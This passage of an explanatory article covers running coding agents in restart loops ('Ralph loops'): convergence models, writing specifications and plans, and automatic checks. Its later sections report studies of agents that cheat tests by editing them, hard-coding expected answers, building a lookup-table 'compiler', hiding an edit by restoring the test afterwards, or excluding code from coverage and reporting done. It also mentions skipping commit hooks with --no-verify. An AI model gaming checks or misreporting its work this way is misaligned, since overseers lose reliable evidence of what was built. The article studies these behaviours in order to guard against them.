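Agents can produce such records on their own. Pakhomov and colleagues took their grid states from 1,350 earlier runs, in 1,074 of which the agent declared itself finished. In 393 of those (37 percent), the grid still had a wrong value that the agent's record showed as successfully entered. The rate depends heavily on the task, since in the AppWorld runs all 72 changes recorded as successful were really there. Still, false records like these are a good reason for Huntley to have his planning agents distrust the existing plan.

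### Does the project converge?

Huntley thinks anyone who uses the method needs faith and "a belief in eventual consistency". The term comes from distributed databases, where copies of the data on different servers may disagree for a while but are guaranteed by design to agree once updates stop. A Ralph loop has no such guarantee that the code will come to match the specification, because a pass can break earlier work.

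A simple model shows how much that matters. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a pass finishes one item with probability p and breaks each finished item with probability r. If F items are finished now, the expected number after the next pass is:

```
F + p − rF
```

Early on, F is small and little can break. The expected damage grows with F until it equals the expected progress at F = p/r. With no items finished at the start, the expected number of finished items after n passes is (p/r) × (1 − (1 − r)^n), up to the size of the specification.

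The following table uses p = 0.6 and a specification with 200 items:

| Passes | No regressions | r = 0.001 | r = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 57 | 47 |
| 200 | 120 | 109 | 76 |
| 400 | 200 | 198 | 104 |
| 800 | 200 | about 200 | 118 |

Without regressions, the loop would finish after about 333 passes. With r = 0.001 it needs about 405, which is slower but tolerable. With r = 0.005 it levels off near 120 items and in practice never finishes. Chance would move the total around that level, typically by only about nine items. For the first hundred passes, the totals at the two regression rates might not look very different.

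A more capable agent doesn't necessarily solve this. If every pass finished an item, so that p = 1, the level at r = 0.005 would rise to exactly 200, and the project would approach completion ever more slowly. Reducing r from 0.005 to 0.001 while leaving p at 0.6 raises the level from 120 to 600, far above the number of items in the specification. At p = 0.6 and r = 0.005, a specification with 100 items can still be finished, but it takes about 357 passes, compared with 167 at r = 0.

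Real projects are less orderly than the model assumes, because a single bad change can stop the whole program from compiling, as Huntley found on some mornings, and a single repair can get it compiling again. Tests that catch damage before the agent commits reduce r, while duplicated and tangled code probably raises it. The model also assumes that every broken item goes back on the plan. If nobody notices the damage, the plan may be empty while the program is broken. *LoopsBench* (2026) found regressions in all four kinds of loop it compared, including Ralph.

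The specification may also grow. Huntley uses "overbaking" for what happens when a loop runs too long, and Dex gives the example of an agent adding post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against future quantum computers. More passes therefore don't guarantee convergence, though it is plausible when the specification is modest, the tests are good, and a person stops the loop in time.

### How much is due to better models?

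The success of Ralph loops might also have little to do with restarting. Models improved a great deal between the first experiments in early 2025 and when the technique became popular a year later, and a better model would have got further in any setup. On this view, the loop is a temporary workaround for weaknesses in the models and harnesses of 2025.

Najt (2026) comes close to this position in *The bitter lesson of the Ralph-Wiggum loop*. The "bitter lesson" is an observation from AI research that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. Najt thinks that giving an agent a precise description of the result and letting it work is another example, and that the skill is in stating the constraints. But she considers the Bash script unnecessary, because harnesses are getting better at continuing until a task is done.

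Huntley's account partly supports her. On the panel, he attributed the wider adoption partly to the holidays, when developers had time to discover what existing models could do. He also said he had limited the method to new projects because earlier models were weaker. Dex said that larger context windows make it less important to keep every pass small and more important to give the agent the right feedback. He thinks the capability that is still missing has to come from the models rather than from managing their context. Zigler gives the restarts much more credit in *Ralph loops make agentic coding reliable with ruthless context resets*, and regards them and simplicity as the secret to shipping reliable code.

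Some reasons for restarting the agent seem likely to weaken. Reasoning models resisted self-conditioning in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, and a larger context window postpones compaction. Repeated attempts will remain useful as long as agents sometimes fail, and they could easily outlast restarting, because a goal command can repeat attempts without emptying the context.

Separating the two explanations would require testing an older and a newer model on the same specifications, both with a restart after every item and in a single session with compaction. The harness, tests and token budget would have to be the same, and each combination would need several runs because results vary. Some projects would have to be much too large for the context window, since a small one wouldn't test the agent's memory. If restarting helped the older model a lot and the newer one hardly at all,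 the "temporary aid" view would be right. If it helped both about equally, the value of a fresh start would not depend on the weaknesses of 2025 models.

LoopsBench comes closest to such a test. Ralph resolved far fewer tasks in it than the best other loop, but the loops were built into different products, so restarting was not the only difference between them.

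## Writing the specification and the plan

Each new agent in a Ralph loop learns what to build from the project's files, so somebody has to describe the finished result before the loop starts. Dex calls the method a great example of declarative specification, in which the files describe the result and leave the steps to the agent. Some tasks are much easier to describe this way than others.

### Which tasks suit a loop

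A port to another programming language suits a loop well because the old program defines what the new one must do. An agent can give both programs the same input and compare the outputs. A migration to a new version of a library is similar, since the software should behave the same afterwards. A clean-up needs a written standard, like the one Dex spent an hour preparing before his six-hour run. A program can measure the agent's progress on test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run.

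In *11 Tips For AI Coding With Ralph Wiggum*, Pocock says he used a loop to raise a command-line tool's test coverage from 16 to 100 percent. He also suggests loops that merge duplicated code or fix linting errors, which are style problems and likely bugs that an automatic checker reports. In *Ship Features in Your Sleep with Ralph Loops*, Hansen recommends the method for repetitive work such as turning 30 interface designs into code. Hansen, an engineer at the geocoding company Geocodio, has used loops only on side projects and prototypes.

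Exploratory work is a bad fit for Ralph loops because the person finds out what they want by trying things. After having a loop build a productivity tool from half a page of notes, Dex concluded that bad specifications give mediocre results, and that someone who doesn't know how they will use and test the software probably won't know what to do with it when it is done. He also concluded that "if you are iterating/exploring, you probably don't want ralph in the first place". On 1 January 2026 he ran loops again, this time to build a tool he needed for his own projects. Five days later he had several repositories and still hadn't checked which of them, if any, solved his problem.

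For exploratory work, an ordinary session with an agent is quicker than a loop. Code now arguably takes so little effort to produce that a loop's bad versions can be thrown away, but somebody still has to look at every version and decide what to change.

Existing projects are harder than new ones because many of their rules aren't written down. For this reason, Hansen would hesitate to use a loop on a large established code base. Pocock adds that agents copy the code around them. A prompt can forbid `any`, which turns off type checking for a value in TypeScript, but an agent that sees `any` throughout the project will use it too.

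Dex's answer is to keep each change small. His team now runs its clean-up loops for a single pass each night and merges the result in the morning. If a large change conflicts with other people's work, he thinks rerunning the loop on the current code is easier than repairing the merge. This works because the prompt describes an end state, which doesn't depend on where the code starts.

An existing project may have no specifications. Farr's playbook includes a contributor's prompt for producing them from the code. The agent traces what the program does and describes it without naming functions, files or libraries, so that another team could rebuild it with different tools. It must document what the code does rather than what its programmers intended, so every bug becomes a requirement. That may be right for an exact port, but if the new program is a replacement, somebody has to remove the bugs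 from the specifications first.

### From a conversation to acceptance criteria

Huntley starts a project by discussing the requirements with the agent at length before asking it to build anything. When the agent understands the task well enough, he tells it to write the specifications, one per file. Farr suggests having Claude interview the user with its built-in question tool, which helps when the idea is vague or there are several reasonable ways to do something.

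Farr puts a topic in a single file if one sentence can describe it without using "and" to join unrelated things. For example, "The color extraction system analyzes images to identify dominant colors" describes a single topic, but a user system that handles authentication, profiles and billing is split into three files.

Each specification needs acceptance criteria, observable results that show whether the work is done. Farr's example is that the program extracts 5 to 10 dominant colours from any uploaded image. He would not specify a clustering algorithm, because the agent can choose one without changing the test. Hansen accepts criteria such as a named test command succeeding or a user seeing a priority menu on a particular page. He rejects "Feature works correctly", "Code is clean" and even "Tests pass", which doesn't identify the tests.

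A criterion can be testable and still too weak. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran, describes agents building a music program whose record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A test that only checked whether the button switched on and off would have passed. The criterion should have been that the user can record a sound and play it back.

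Rajasekaran also left technical detail out of the specification, to keep an early mistake from spreading into everything the agents built from it. A planning agent expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Before each stage of the work, the agent writing the code and a second agent that judged it agreed on exactly what they would test. The stage for the level editor in a tool for making video games had 27 criteria. Farr sets the tests earlier, during the planning pass, which derives them from the acceptance criteria and lists them beside each task. He says he is still evaluating this idea.

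The planning agent also expanded the scope. It turned a one-sentence request for a game maker into 16 features, including music, an AI level designer and shareable links that nobody had asked for. Without the planner, the coding agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. Rajasekaran had told the planner to be ambitious, so it was following instructions, but the additions are a good reason to read a specification that an agent has written.

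The plan then divides the specifications into items small enough for one pass. Pocock gives the example of changing one function's parameters and checking that the tests and types still pass. He considers renaming one variable too small, because the agent has to pick a task and explore the project at the start of every pass. The right size also depends on the model. Rajasekaran's harness divided the work into stages for Claude Opus 4.5, but with Opus 4.6 the coding agent worked coherently for over two hours without them.

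Pocock and Huntley disagree about how to order the tasks. Huntley lets the agent decide which is most important. Pocock finds that, without guidance, agents often take the first or easiest item, so his prompt puts architectural decisions and connections between modules first and polish last. He prefers to watch the early architectural work himself because everything later depends on it.

If the loop should work on only part of a project, Farr makes a separate plan for that part. He considers it unreliable to give agents the full plan and tell them to stick to one feature, which he estimates works 70 to 80 percent of the time. He doesn't explain where the estimate comes from. If it works 80 percent of the time and the passes are independent, a loop has about an 11 percent chance of staying on the feature for ten passes in a row (0.8^10).

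### A worked example

Suppose the request is "make something that gets rid of duplicate photos". An agent could reasonably build a program that deletes files, and it would have to guess what counts as a duplicate. In the conversation, the person explains that duplicates are files with identical contents, that the oldest copy should stay, and that the program must never delete anything. The agent writes `specs/duplicates.md`:

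```
The program moves extra copies of identical photos to a separate folder.

Acceptance criteria
1. Given three identical photos with different names, the program leaves
   the oldest in place and moves the other two to duplicates/.
2. Given two different photos with the same name in separate subfolders,
   the program moves neither.
3. With --dry-run, the program prints the moves it would make, and every
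   file stays where it was.

Defaults (the user did not decide these)
- A resized or edited copy counts as a different photo.
- If two copies have the same date, the first path alphabetically stays.
```

The list of defaults follows advice in Thoughtworks' *Engineering the harness*. If a developer skips a question, the harness should record the default it used so that people can inspect it.

A planning pass turns the specification into five items, with a test for each:

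```
1. List every photo in a folder and its subfolders
   Test: finds a photo two folders down, ignores a text file
2. Group photos with identical contents
   Test: different photos named IMG_1.jpg go into separate groups
3. Choose which copy in each group stays
   Test: the oldest, or the first path if the dates are equal
4. Add --dry-run
   Test: criterion 3
5. Move the other copies to duplicates/
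   Test: criteria 1 and 2
```

The dry run comes before the real moves so that the person can look at the program's choices before it touches any files.

Even this short specification has gaps. `duplicates/` might be inside the folder the program searches, so a second run would find the copies the first run moved. The specification also doesn't define which file types count as photos. Each gap takes one line to fix now, but could take several passes to fix once other code depends on it.

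### A free-text plan or a feature list

Huntley's `fix_plan.md` is free text, which the agent can reword, reorder or cut. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a more rigid design. Anthropic's engineers had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop with only a high-level prompt, such as building a clone of the claude.ai website, and the model failed in two ways. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving the next agent with a half-built feature and no explanation. Later in a project, an agent would see that a lot already worked and declare the job done.

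Their solution was to give the first session a different prompt. This "initializer" agent writes a start-up script, a progress log and a list of features, and makes the first commit. For the claude.ai clone, the list had over 200 features, all marked as failing at the start. An agent that thinks the job is done then has a list that shows otherwise. The same design applied to the photo program would include this entry:

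```
{
  "description": "Different photos with the same name stay in place",
  "steps": [
    "Put two different photos named IMG_1.jpg in separate subfolders",
    "Run the program",
    "Check that neither file has moved"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

Here `passes` means that the feature works, and does not refer to passes of the loop. The format is JSON, a strict notation for structured data. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the model was less likely to change or overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a light format for ordinary text. Coding agents are supposed to change only the `passes` field, as JR Academy explains in its guide to the design.

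The two formats differ in several ways:

| | Free-text plan | Feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Work still to do | Every required feature, finished or not |
| Finishing an item | The agent removes it | The agent sets `passes` to true |
| A finished feature breaks | Somebody has to write a new item | Somebody sets `passes` back to false |
| Nothing left to do | The plan is empty | Every entry is true |
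| Length | Shrinks as work finishes | Stays the same or grows |

The feature list is better for tracking regressions because it keeps the description of a broken feature and the steps for checking it. Pocock uses this to correct a loop while it runs. If he finds that the agent built a feature wrongly, he sets `passes` back to false and adds a note, and a later agent works on it.

Farr prefers Markdown because it uses fewer tokens. The entry that Anthropic published uses roughly 100 tokens, so 200 similar entries would use about 20,000, four times what Farr allows for the specifications. An agent can read fewer tokens by using a command that prints only the failing entries.

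A flag is also only as reliable as the agent that sets it. JR Academy's version adds an empty `evidence` list to every entry, where the agent can record how it checked the feature. A feature that the first agent forgot to list has no flag, whereas in Huntley's method the agent looks for missing work in every planning pass.

Nobody seems to have compared the two formats in a controlled experiment. *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, 2026) audited 246 repositories and reviewed 57 publications. Almost the only proper measurement it found was a comparison of eight harnesses, in which the same model's success rate on 25 tasks ranged from 68 to 88 percent. The advice on specifications and plans comes from experience, often on one person's projects. A feature list is probably the safer choice for a long project with many separate features, and free text is enough for something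 like the photo program.

### How bad specifications show themselves

If the agents write the right feature with the wrong technical patterns, Huntley changes the shared code they copy from. If they build the wrong thing completely, he suspects the specifications are at fault.

Huntley's own worst specification had contradictory definitions of a keyword, which he missed for a month. It covered CURSED's lexer, the part of the compiler that divides source code into keywords, names and symbols. An agent that corrected the code to match one definition created a mismatch with the other. Huntley doesn't describe in detail what the agents did. The rule in his prompt about correcting inconsistent specifications specifically mentions "types and lexical tokens", and it may well come from this mistake.

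A contradiction like this should be visible in the git history, because agents keep changing the same code back and forth. Farr's playbook has a special loop for auditing specifications, but its rules cover file names, the scope of each topic and the removal of technical detail, not contradictions. Anyone using the loop should add a rule to check for them.

Dex's productivity tool failed differently, because its specifications described the wrong thing and he hadn't really read them. An agent that derives its tests from a wrong specification will test for the wrong thing, so the loop can finish items and pass its tests while building the wrong software. The only remedy is for somebody who knows what the software is for to read the specifications before the loop starts.

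Pocock's specification left a loophole that let the agent skip some of the tests he wanted. He wanted tests for every command in his command-line tool, including some that the code marked as internal but that he used himself. After three passes, the agent reported "Done with all user-facing commands". It had decided that the internal commands weren't user-facing and had set the coverage tool to ignore them.

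This also makes the measurement useless as a check. If a program has 1,000 lines and the tests run 800 of them, coverage is 80 percent. If the agent marks the other 200 as ignored, the reported coverage rises to 100 percent without any new tests. Pocock recommends naming the files that count, the exact stopping condition and the edge cases that the agent must not exclude.

*that time it tried to delete all my tests* (2026), a blog post about an agent with a similar habit, recommends thinking of the model as a "lazy pedant" when writing a prompt. For each criterion, the prompt writer asks how an agent could technically meet it without doing what the writer wanted. In Pocock's case, the answer would have been to reduce the number of lines counted.

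### Stale plans and mistaken notes

A plan can be wrong even if the specifications are right. An agent may finish an item without removing it from the plan, or add a feature that already exists because its search didn't find the code. A person may change a specification after the planning pass. In a long project, finished items also pile up, and every new agent has to read them.

Huntley therefore throws his plan away often, because the agents have either run out of items or gone completely off track. He calls the timing a matter of taste. A new planning pass doesn't have to rely on what earlier agents believed they had finished. But a bad plan can influence an agent that reads it, even if the prompt warns of mistakes, and deleting the file prevents this.

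Deleting the plan also deletes discoveries that are recorded nowhere else. In the earlier expense program example, an agent noted that `add` accepted 30 February as a date. If somebody deletes the plan before an agent fixes the bug, a planning pass will find it again only if an agent happens to check how the code handles dates. It is safer to first turn such notes into failing tests or copy them into the specifications.

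Notes about how the project works cause a different problem, because later agents tend to trust them. Hansen's agents end each entry in `progress.txt` with lessons for later passes, such as that the project uses a particular library for enums instead of PHP's built-in ones. Such a note saves later agents from having to find this out again, but if it is false, they may write code that depends on it.

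Suppose the first agent on the photo program tests its code on a folder that contains only PNG images, and writes a note that all photos are PNG files. The second agent relies on that note and writes grouping code that skips other formats. The fifth agent writes its tests with PNG files, and the tests pass. The finished program ignores every JPEG, the format most cameras use. Deleting the note is no longer enough to fix this, because the code and the tests repeat the mistake and, as Pocock observed, agents follow the code they find.

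Pakhomov and colleagues planted false reports of success in agents' records, which did similar damage even though those agents had only one wrong record to deal with. In a loop, each pass can add another file consistent with the first mistake.

Pocock deletes `progress.txt` at the end of each sprint, a short period of planned work, because he considers it a record of that work and not permanent documentation. This limits how long a false note stays in the file. Notes are also easier to check if they include their evidence. If the first agent had written "All 12 files in `test-photos/` are PNG", the second would have known how few files the first had checked. If a false note is missed, the person can use git to find the commit that added it, then review later commits for code that relied on it.

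## Checking the work automatically

A Ralph loop keeps any work that passes its checks, including faulty work, and later agents build on it. A good specification doesn't prevent this, because an agent can misread the specification and still mark an item as finished.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler, checking it against the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs that a compiler must translate correctly. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, then ran their own tests on the compiler. It passed over 97 percent of those that combined several features in a valid program, but it also accepted programs that a C compiler has to reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The torture suite hadn't caught this because it doesn't test whether a compiler rejects invalid programs.

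Huntley calls automatic checks "backpressure", meaning anything that pushes back against bad code. He writes that generating code is now easy and the hard part is making sure it is the right code.

### What each kind of check catches

The common checks detect different things:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Code that breaks the rules of the language | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
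| Type checker | Text where a number belongs, missing fields | Wrong values of the right type |
| Linter or other static analysis | Unused code, likely bugs, some security holes | Faults that depend on what the program is for |
| Unit tests | Wrong results from a single function | Functions that work alone but not together |
| End-to-end tests | Features that fail when someone uses the whole program | Actions that the tests don't perform |
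| Comparison with an existing program | Different output for the same input | Inputs nobody tried, bugs that both programs share |
| Review by a second model | Misread requirements, suspicious shortcuts | Hard to predict, since reviews vary |

Suppose an agent writes this placeholder for the earlier photo program, which has to find identical photos:

```
def find_duplicates(photos: list[Path]) -> list[list[Path]]:
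    return []
```

The function runs without an error, and a type checker accepts it, since an empty list is a valid list of groups. It also passes a test of the second acceptance criterion, which requires two different photos with the same name to stay in place, because the program never moves anything. It fails a test of the first criterion, which requires two files to move.

End-to-end tests can have the same weakness. In *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, Kenny (2026) warns of screens that look complete but store nothing. His tests send a request the way a user would, then check both the reply and the saved data.

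Python and similar languages don't check types before a program runs. Huntley insists on adding a type checker or static analyser to such projects and predicts a "bonfire of outcomes" without one.

A check must also be able to stop bad work. Pocock's prompt forbids the agent to commit if the types, tests or linter fail, but an agent can ignore a prompt. He thinks the best setup blocks the commit itself. Git can do this with a pre-commit hook, a script that runs before each commit, but an agent can skip the hook with the `--no-verify` option. The final check is safer in the script that runs the loop, where it can run after the agent has exited.

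### Strictness and speed

Rust's compiler rejects many mistakes that other compilers accept. Huntley chose Rust for CURSED because he wanted "extreme correctness" in a compiler. This slowed his loop, because models seldom write correct Rust at the first attempt and each attempt takes a long time to compile. He doesn't recommend Rust for every loop and says the choice of language takes experimentation.

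The delay adds up over a night. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes on each pass and runs the checks four times. If each run takes one minute, the agent can finish about 34 passes in eight hours. If each run takes ten minutes, it can finish nine. The slower checks would have to catch a lot of bad work to make up for the 25 lost passes.

One compromise is Huntley's rule of running only the tests for the code the agent has just changed. This is quick but misses anything the change broke elsewhere, so it makes sense to run the full set once at the end of the pass.

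### An acceptance gate in practice

*BenchmarkAnything* has an unusually clear set of checks. Each program that its agents prepare for gem5, a processor simulator, must meet three criteria before the loop accepts it:

1. It is a single file that includes all the libraries it needs, because the simulation can't load them separately.
2. It runs to the end on an ordinary processor without crashing.
3. It executes enough instructions to fill a warm-up of one billion and a measurement of 100 million.

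If a program fails, a repair agent reads the error messages and gives the main agent specific advice for the next attempt. This continues until the program meets all three criteria or the loop reaches its limit. A second check then runs the program in gem5, since some programs work on a real processor but not in the simulator. If a repair agent can't fix a problem found in this check, the main agent has to rebuild the program under stricter rules.

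With this setup, 93 percent of the projects the search agents selected became usable benchmarks. The model, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged only about 30,000 tokens per benchmark. The gate suits a loop well because a script can measure all three criteria without relying on an agent's opinion.

None of the criteria compares the program's output with the original's. A compression program that produced corrupt files could pass, as long as it ran for long enough and exited normally. This is a real risk because agents make repairs by replacing libraries, removing dependencies and substituting empty versions of optional features to get everything into one file. The 93 percent is the share of projects that passed the gate, not the share that still work correctly.

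### What a leaky check lets through

Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the check accepts wrong work with probability f. If the check always accepts right work, an attempt can end in three ways:

```
right and accepted:   p
wrong and accepted:   (1 − p) × f
wrong and rejected:   (1 − p) × (1 − f)
```

After a rejection, the loop tries again with the same chances. It stops at the first accepted attempt, which is right with probability:

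```
p / (p + (1 − p) × f)
```

With f = 0.05, the accepted work is right 90 percent of the time if p = 0.3, but only 29 percent of the time if p = 0.02. The same check is therefore much less trustworthy on a task that the agent can rarely do:

| Chance that an attempt is right | f = 0.01 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.3 | 98% | 90% | 68% |
| p = 0.1 | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| p = 0.02 | 67% | 29% | 9% |

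Running the loop for longer makes it more likely that an attempt will pass, but doesn't make a passing attempt more likely to be correct. At p = 0.02 and f = 0.05, the loop takes between 14 and 15 attempts on average to produce one that the check accepts. A person should review an item that passed only after many failures more closely than one that passed immediately.

Small error rates also add up over a project. Even at 90 percent, a plan with 200 finished items would contain about 21 wrong ones.

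If a second check also accepts 5 percent of wrong work, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the two together accept 0.25 percent. At p = 0.02, this raises the share of accepted work that is right from 29 to 89 percent. In practice the mistakes are seldom independent. For example, if an agent misunderstands the specification and then writes both the code and the tests, the wrong code is likely to pass.

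The formula also assumes that p and f are constant and that every attempt starts fresh, although code from failed attempts may stay in the folder. It assumes, too, that the check never rejects correct work. If unreliable tests rejected half of it, the 90 percent would fall to 81 percent.

Sometimes f can be calculated. *Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) describes a loop that repairs flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code hasn't changed. The loop stops once the full set of tests has passed three times in a row. If one test still fails in a fifth of runs, it has a 51 percent chance of passing all three times (0.8^3). Requiring ten passes in a row would reduce that to 11 percent, but would take more than three times as long.

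The most doubtful assumption is that wrong work passes only by accident. An agent that can read a test can write wrong code that is certain to pass it, in which case f, the probability that wrong work passes, is 1 for that attempt.

### How often agents cheat the checks

Reward hacking is satisfying a check without doing the work it was meant to measure. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. Huntley noticed that Claude tends to write placeholders, and he thinks it does so because training rewarded models for code that compiles. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), as cited by Zhao and colleagues, gives his guess some support. It found that additional reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent.

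*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating directly by giving agents existing programming tasks with tests altered to contradict the written specifications. The agents are told that the specification takes priority, so they can pass only by cheating. When one expected result was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real projects with many files, and on 2.9 percent of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which each involve a single function.

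The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, although their instructions forbade it. Some wrote special cases, such as code that checks for a test's exact input and returns the expected answer. Others returned an object that counts as equal to everything, or counted the calls to a function so that it could return a different result the second time it received the same input. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

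A year later, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 percent of the impossible tasks, the more capable Opus 5.5 on 2.8 percent and the smaller Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 percent. All three cheated by writing special cases. In three runs, Sonnet also edited a test so that it would pass, ran it, and then restored the original, which left no trace in the final files.

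Ghosh analysed 55 cheats and found that 16 were already in the agent's first version of the code, before it had run any tests. An empty context window does not prevent a shortcut that the agent takes as soon as it reads the test. The study was small, with one author, models from one company and tasks of one function each.

Tests that use impossible tasks probably overstate how often agents cheat on ordinary work, but people do create such tasks by accident. Huntley's specification gave a keyword two opposing definitions, which made the task impossible for any agent that had to pass tests of both.

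Zhao and colleagues used 30 tasks, all possible to complete, ranging from a program that reads JSON files to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of the individual features. The researchers withheld a second set of tests that combined the same features, as the specification required, and measured how much lower the agents scored on these than on the visible tests. They ran the agents in three kinds of outer loop, one of them modelled on Huntley's.

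Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, whichever loop it ran in. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant case was another C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones, but the loop selected the fake because it had the higher visible score. When a loop is used to port a program, an agent with access to the old program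 can likewise make the new one copy its answers.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents had built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't find columns that came from another table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but many programmers would call it an ordinary bug, and telling an agent not to cheat won't help it design a better database.

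Cheating has also made it harder to measure what models can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. Counting cheating as success raised the figure to more than 270 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reported. METR considers none of these figures robust. Someone who judges a Ralph loop only by whether its tests pass also counts any cheating as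 success.

### Asking the agent not to cheat

The easiest countermeasure is to add a sentence to the prompt. In Ghosh's baseline, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. Adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced that to one. "This session is recorded" and a notice that a person would review the work each reduced it to six. Sonnet's results on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

Prompts against cheating work less well on larger projects. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated on over 85 percent of the small tasks with contradictory tests when the prompt only told it not to modify the tests. A prompt that told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code around that test, reduced this to 1 percent. On SWE-bench, using a strict prompt instead of a loose one reduced cheating only from 66 to 54 percent.

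Letting the agent give up had a larger effect there. When agents could end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Huntley's prompt has no such option and tells the agent to repair failing tests. A Ralph loop could instead let the agent write down why a test seems wrong and move on to another item. A person would have to read these notes, and an agent might use the option to avoid difficult work.

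It also helps to ask the agent what it did. Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats while working. When Ghosh asked the models for a final report that included anything the user should know, they disclosed all 55 cheats, three of which were Haiku's. Ghosh's request encouraged disclosure, and an agent may be less open if it expects a bad report to get its work rejected.

### Protecting and hiding the tests

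An agent that can't edit a test can't pass by weakening it. Kenny divides the files in his project into three groups. The agent may change ordinary code freely, may only propose changes to some files, and may not touch the files that determine the score. It can add a test for a new fault but can't weaken an existing test. This suits a Ralph loop, where agents write most of the tests and a person can still protect the few that matter most.

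A version of the loop with protected tests could look like this:

```
while true; do
    before=$(git rev-parse HEAD)
    cat PROMPT_build.md | claude -p --dangerously-skip-permissions
    if ~/checks/run.sh; then
        git push
    else
        git reset --hard "$before"
    fi
done
```

The script records the current commit, runs the agent, and then runs tests that the person keeps outside the project in `~/checks`. If the tests fail, the script resets the project to the recorded commit. Tests for features that don't exist yet would always fail, so `run.sh` should only require that everything that worked before still works and that the item the agent says it has finished works too. The agent needs a sandbox that keeps it from reaching `~/checks` or pushing commits itself. `run.sh` should also use a sandbox, because it runs code that nobody has read. However, the reset deletes any notes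 the agent committed about what went wrong, so the next agent may repeat the mistake.

An agent that can read the tests can still write special cases to pass them, even if it can't edit them. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests helped most with models such as Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing the tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

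Hidden tests lose their value if the loop shows the agent exactly why each one failed, because after enough passes the agent has seen most of the test set. Telling the agent only which feature failed is better, although it makes the fault harder to find. The tests also have to be stored where the agent can't access them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) studies this kind of cheating by leaving solutions and held-out tests where agents can find them and recording every access. It treats its counts as a minimum, because agents may also cheat in ways the benchmark doesn't record.

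Adding more visible tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues showed the agents tests that combined several features, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. They think more tests help when an agent can do the work but lacks the information, and can hurt when the task is too hard for it.

### A separate evaluator

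Asking an agent to criticise its own work is unreliable. Before SpecBench, the same researchers had agents optimise code for graphics processors and periodically review whether they were exploiting the score (reward hacking). When the review had a 15 percent chance of running after each step, reward hacking fell from 78.5 to 61.5 percent, but it didn't fall when the chance was 10 or 20 percent. On a second benchmark, reward hacking rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent when agents ran the review after every apparent improvement.

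Zarar has Claude repair the tests and Codex review the result. Codex sees only the changed code and must return a verdict in a fixed format that the script can read. If it requests changes, Claude makes them and Codex reviews the code again, up to five times. In one case, Codex flagged that Claude had put a test's assertions, the lines that decide whether it passes, inside a function whose errors the program ignores. The test could have passed even when an assertion failed.

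In Rajasekaran's harness, the coding agent and the evaluator agree on the tests beforehand, which makes it harder for the evaluator to lower its standards to fit what the coding agent built.

Evaluators do well on small tasks. Ghosh's evaluator, another copy of Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats but wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules caught 27 of the cheats. The evaluators Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on small tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench, which is closer to what a Ralph loop produces. Even an evaluator that misses half the wrong work is useful, because it halves f. At p = 0.02 and f = 0.05, that raises the share of correct work from 29 to 45 percent, provided the evaluator never rejects correct work.

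An evaluator's judgement needs checking too. Kenny treats a model's assessment of a screen design only as evidence until the model's rankings agree with repeated rankings by people.

### Notes on why a test exists

Huntley's rule that agents must explain each test also helps protect the tests, though he hasn't measured how much. In the photo program, a test might require that a resized copy stays in place. An agent could easily think the test is wrong, since the copy looks the same as the original. A comment saying that the user wants to keep edited versions would prevent that.

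An agent can ignore a note, and it may have misunderstood the test's purpose when it wrote the note. Notes are most useful for the many tests that agents must be able to change, because a reviewer can compare the changed test with its stated purpose.

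## Limiting what an unattended agent can reach

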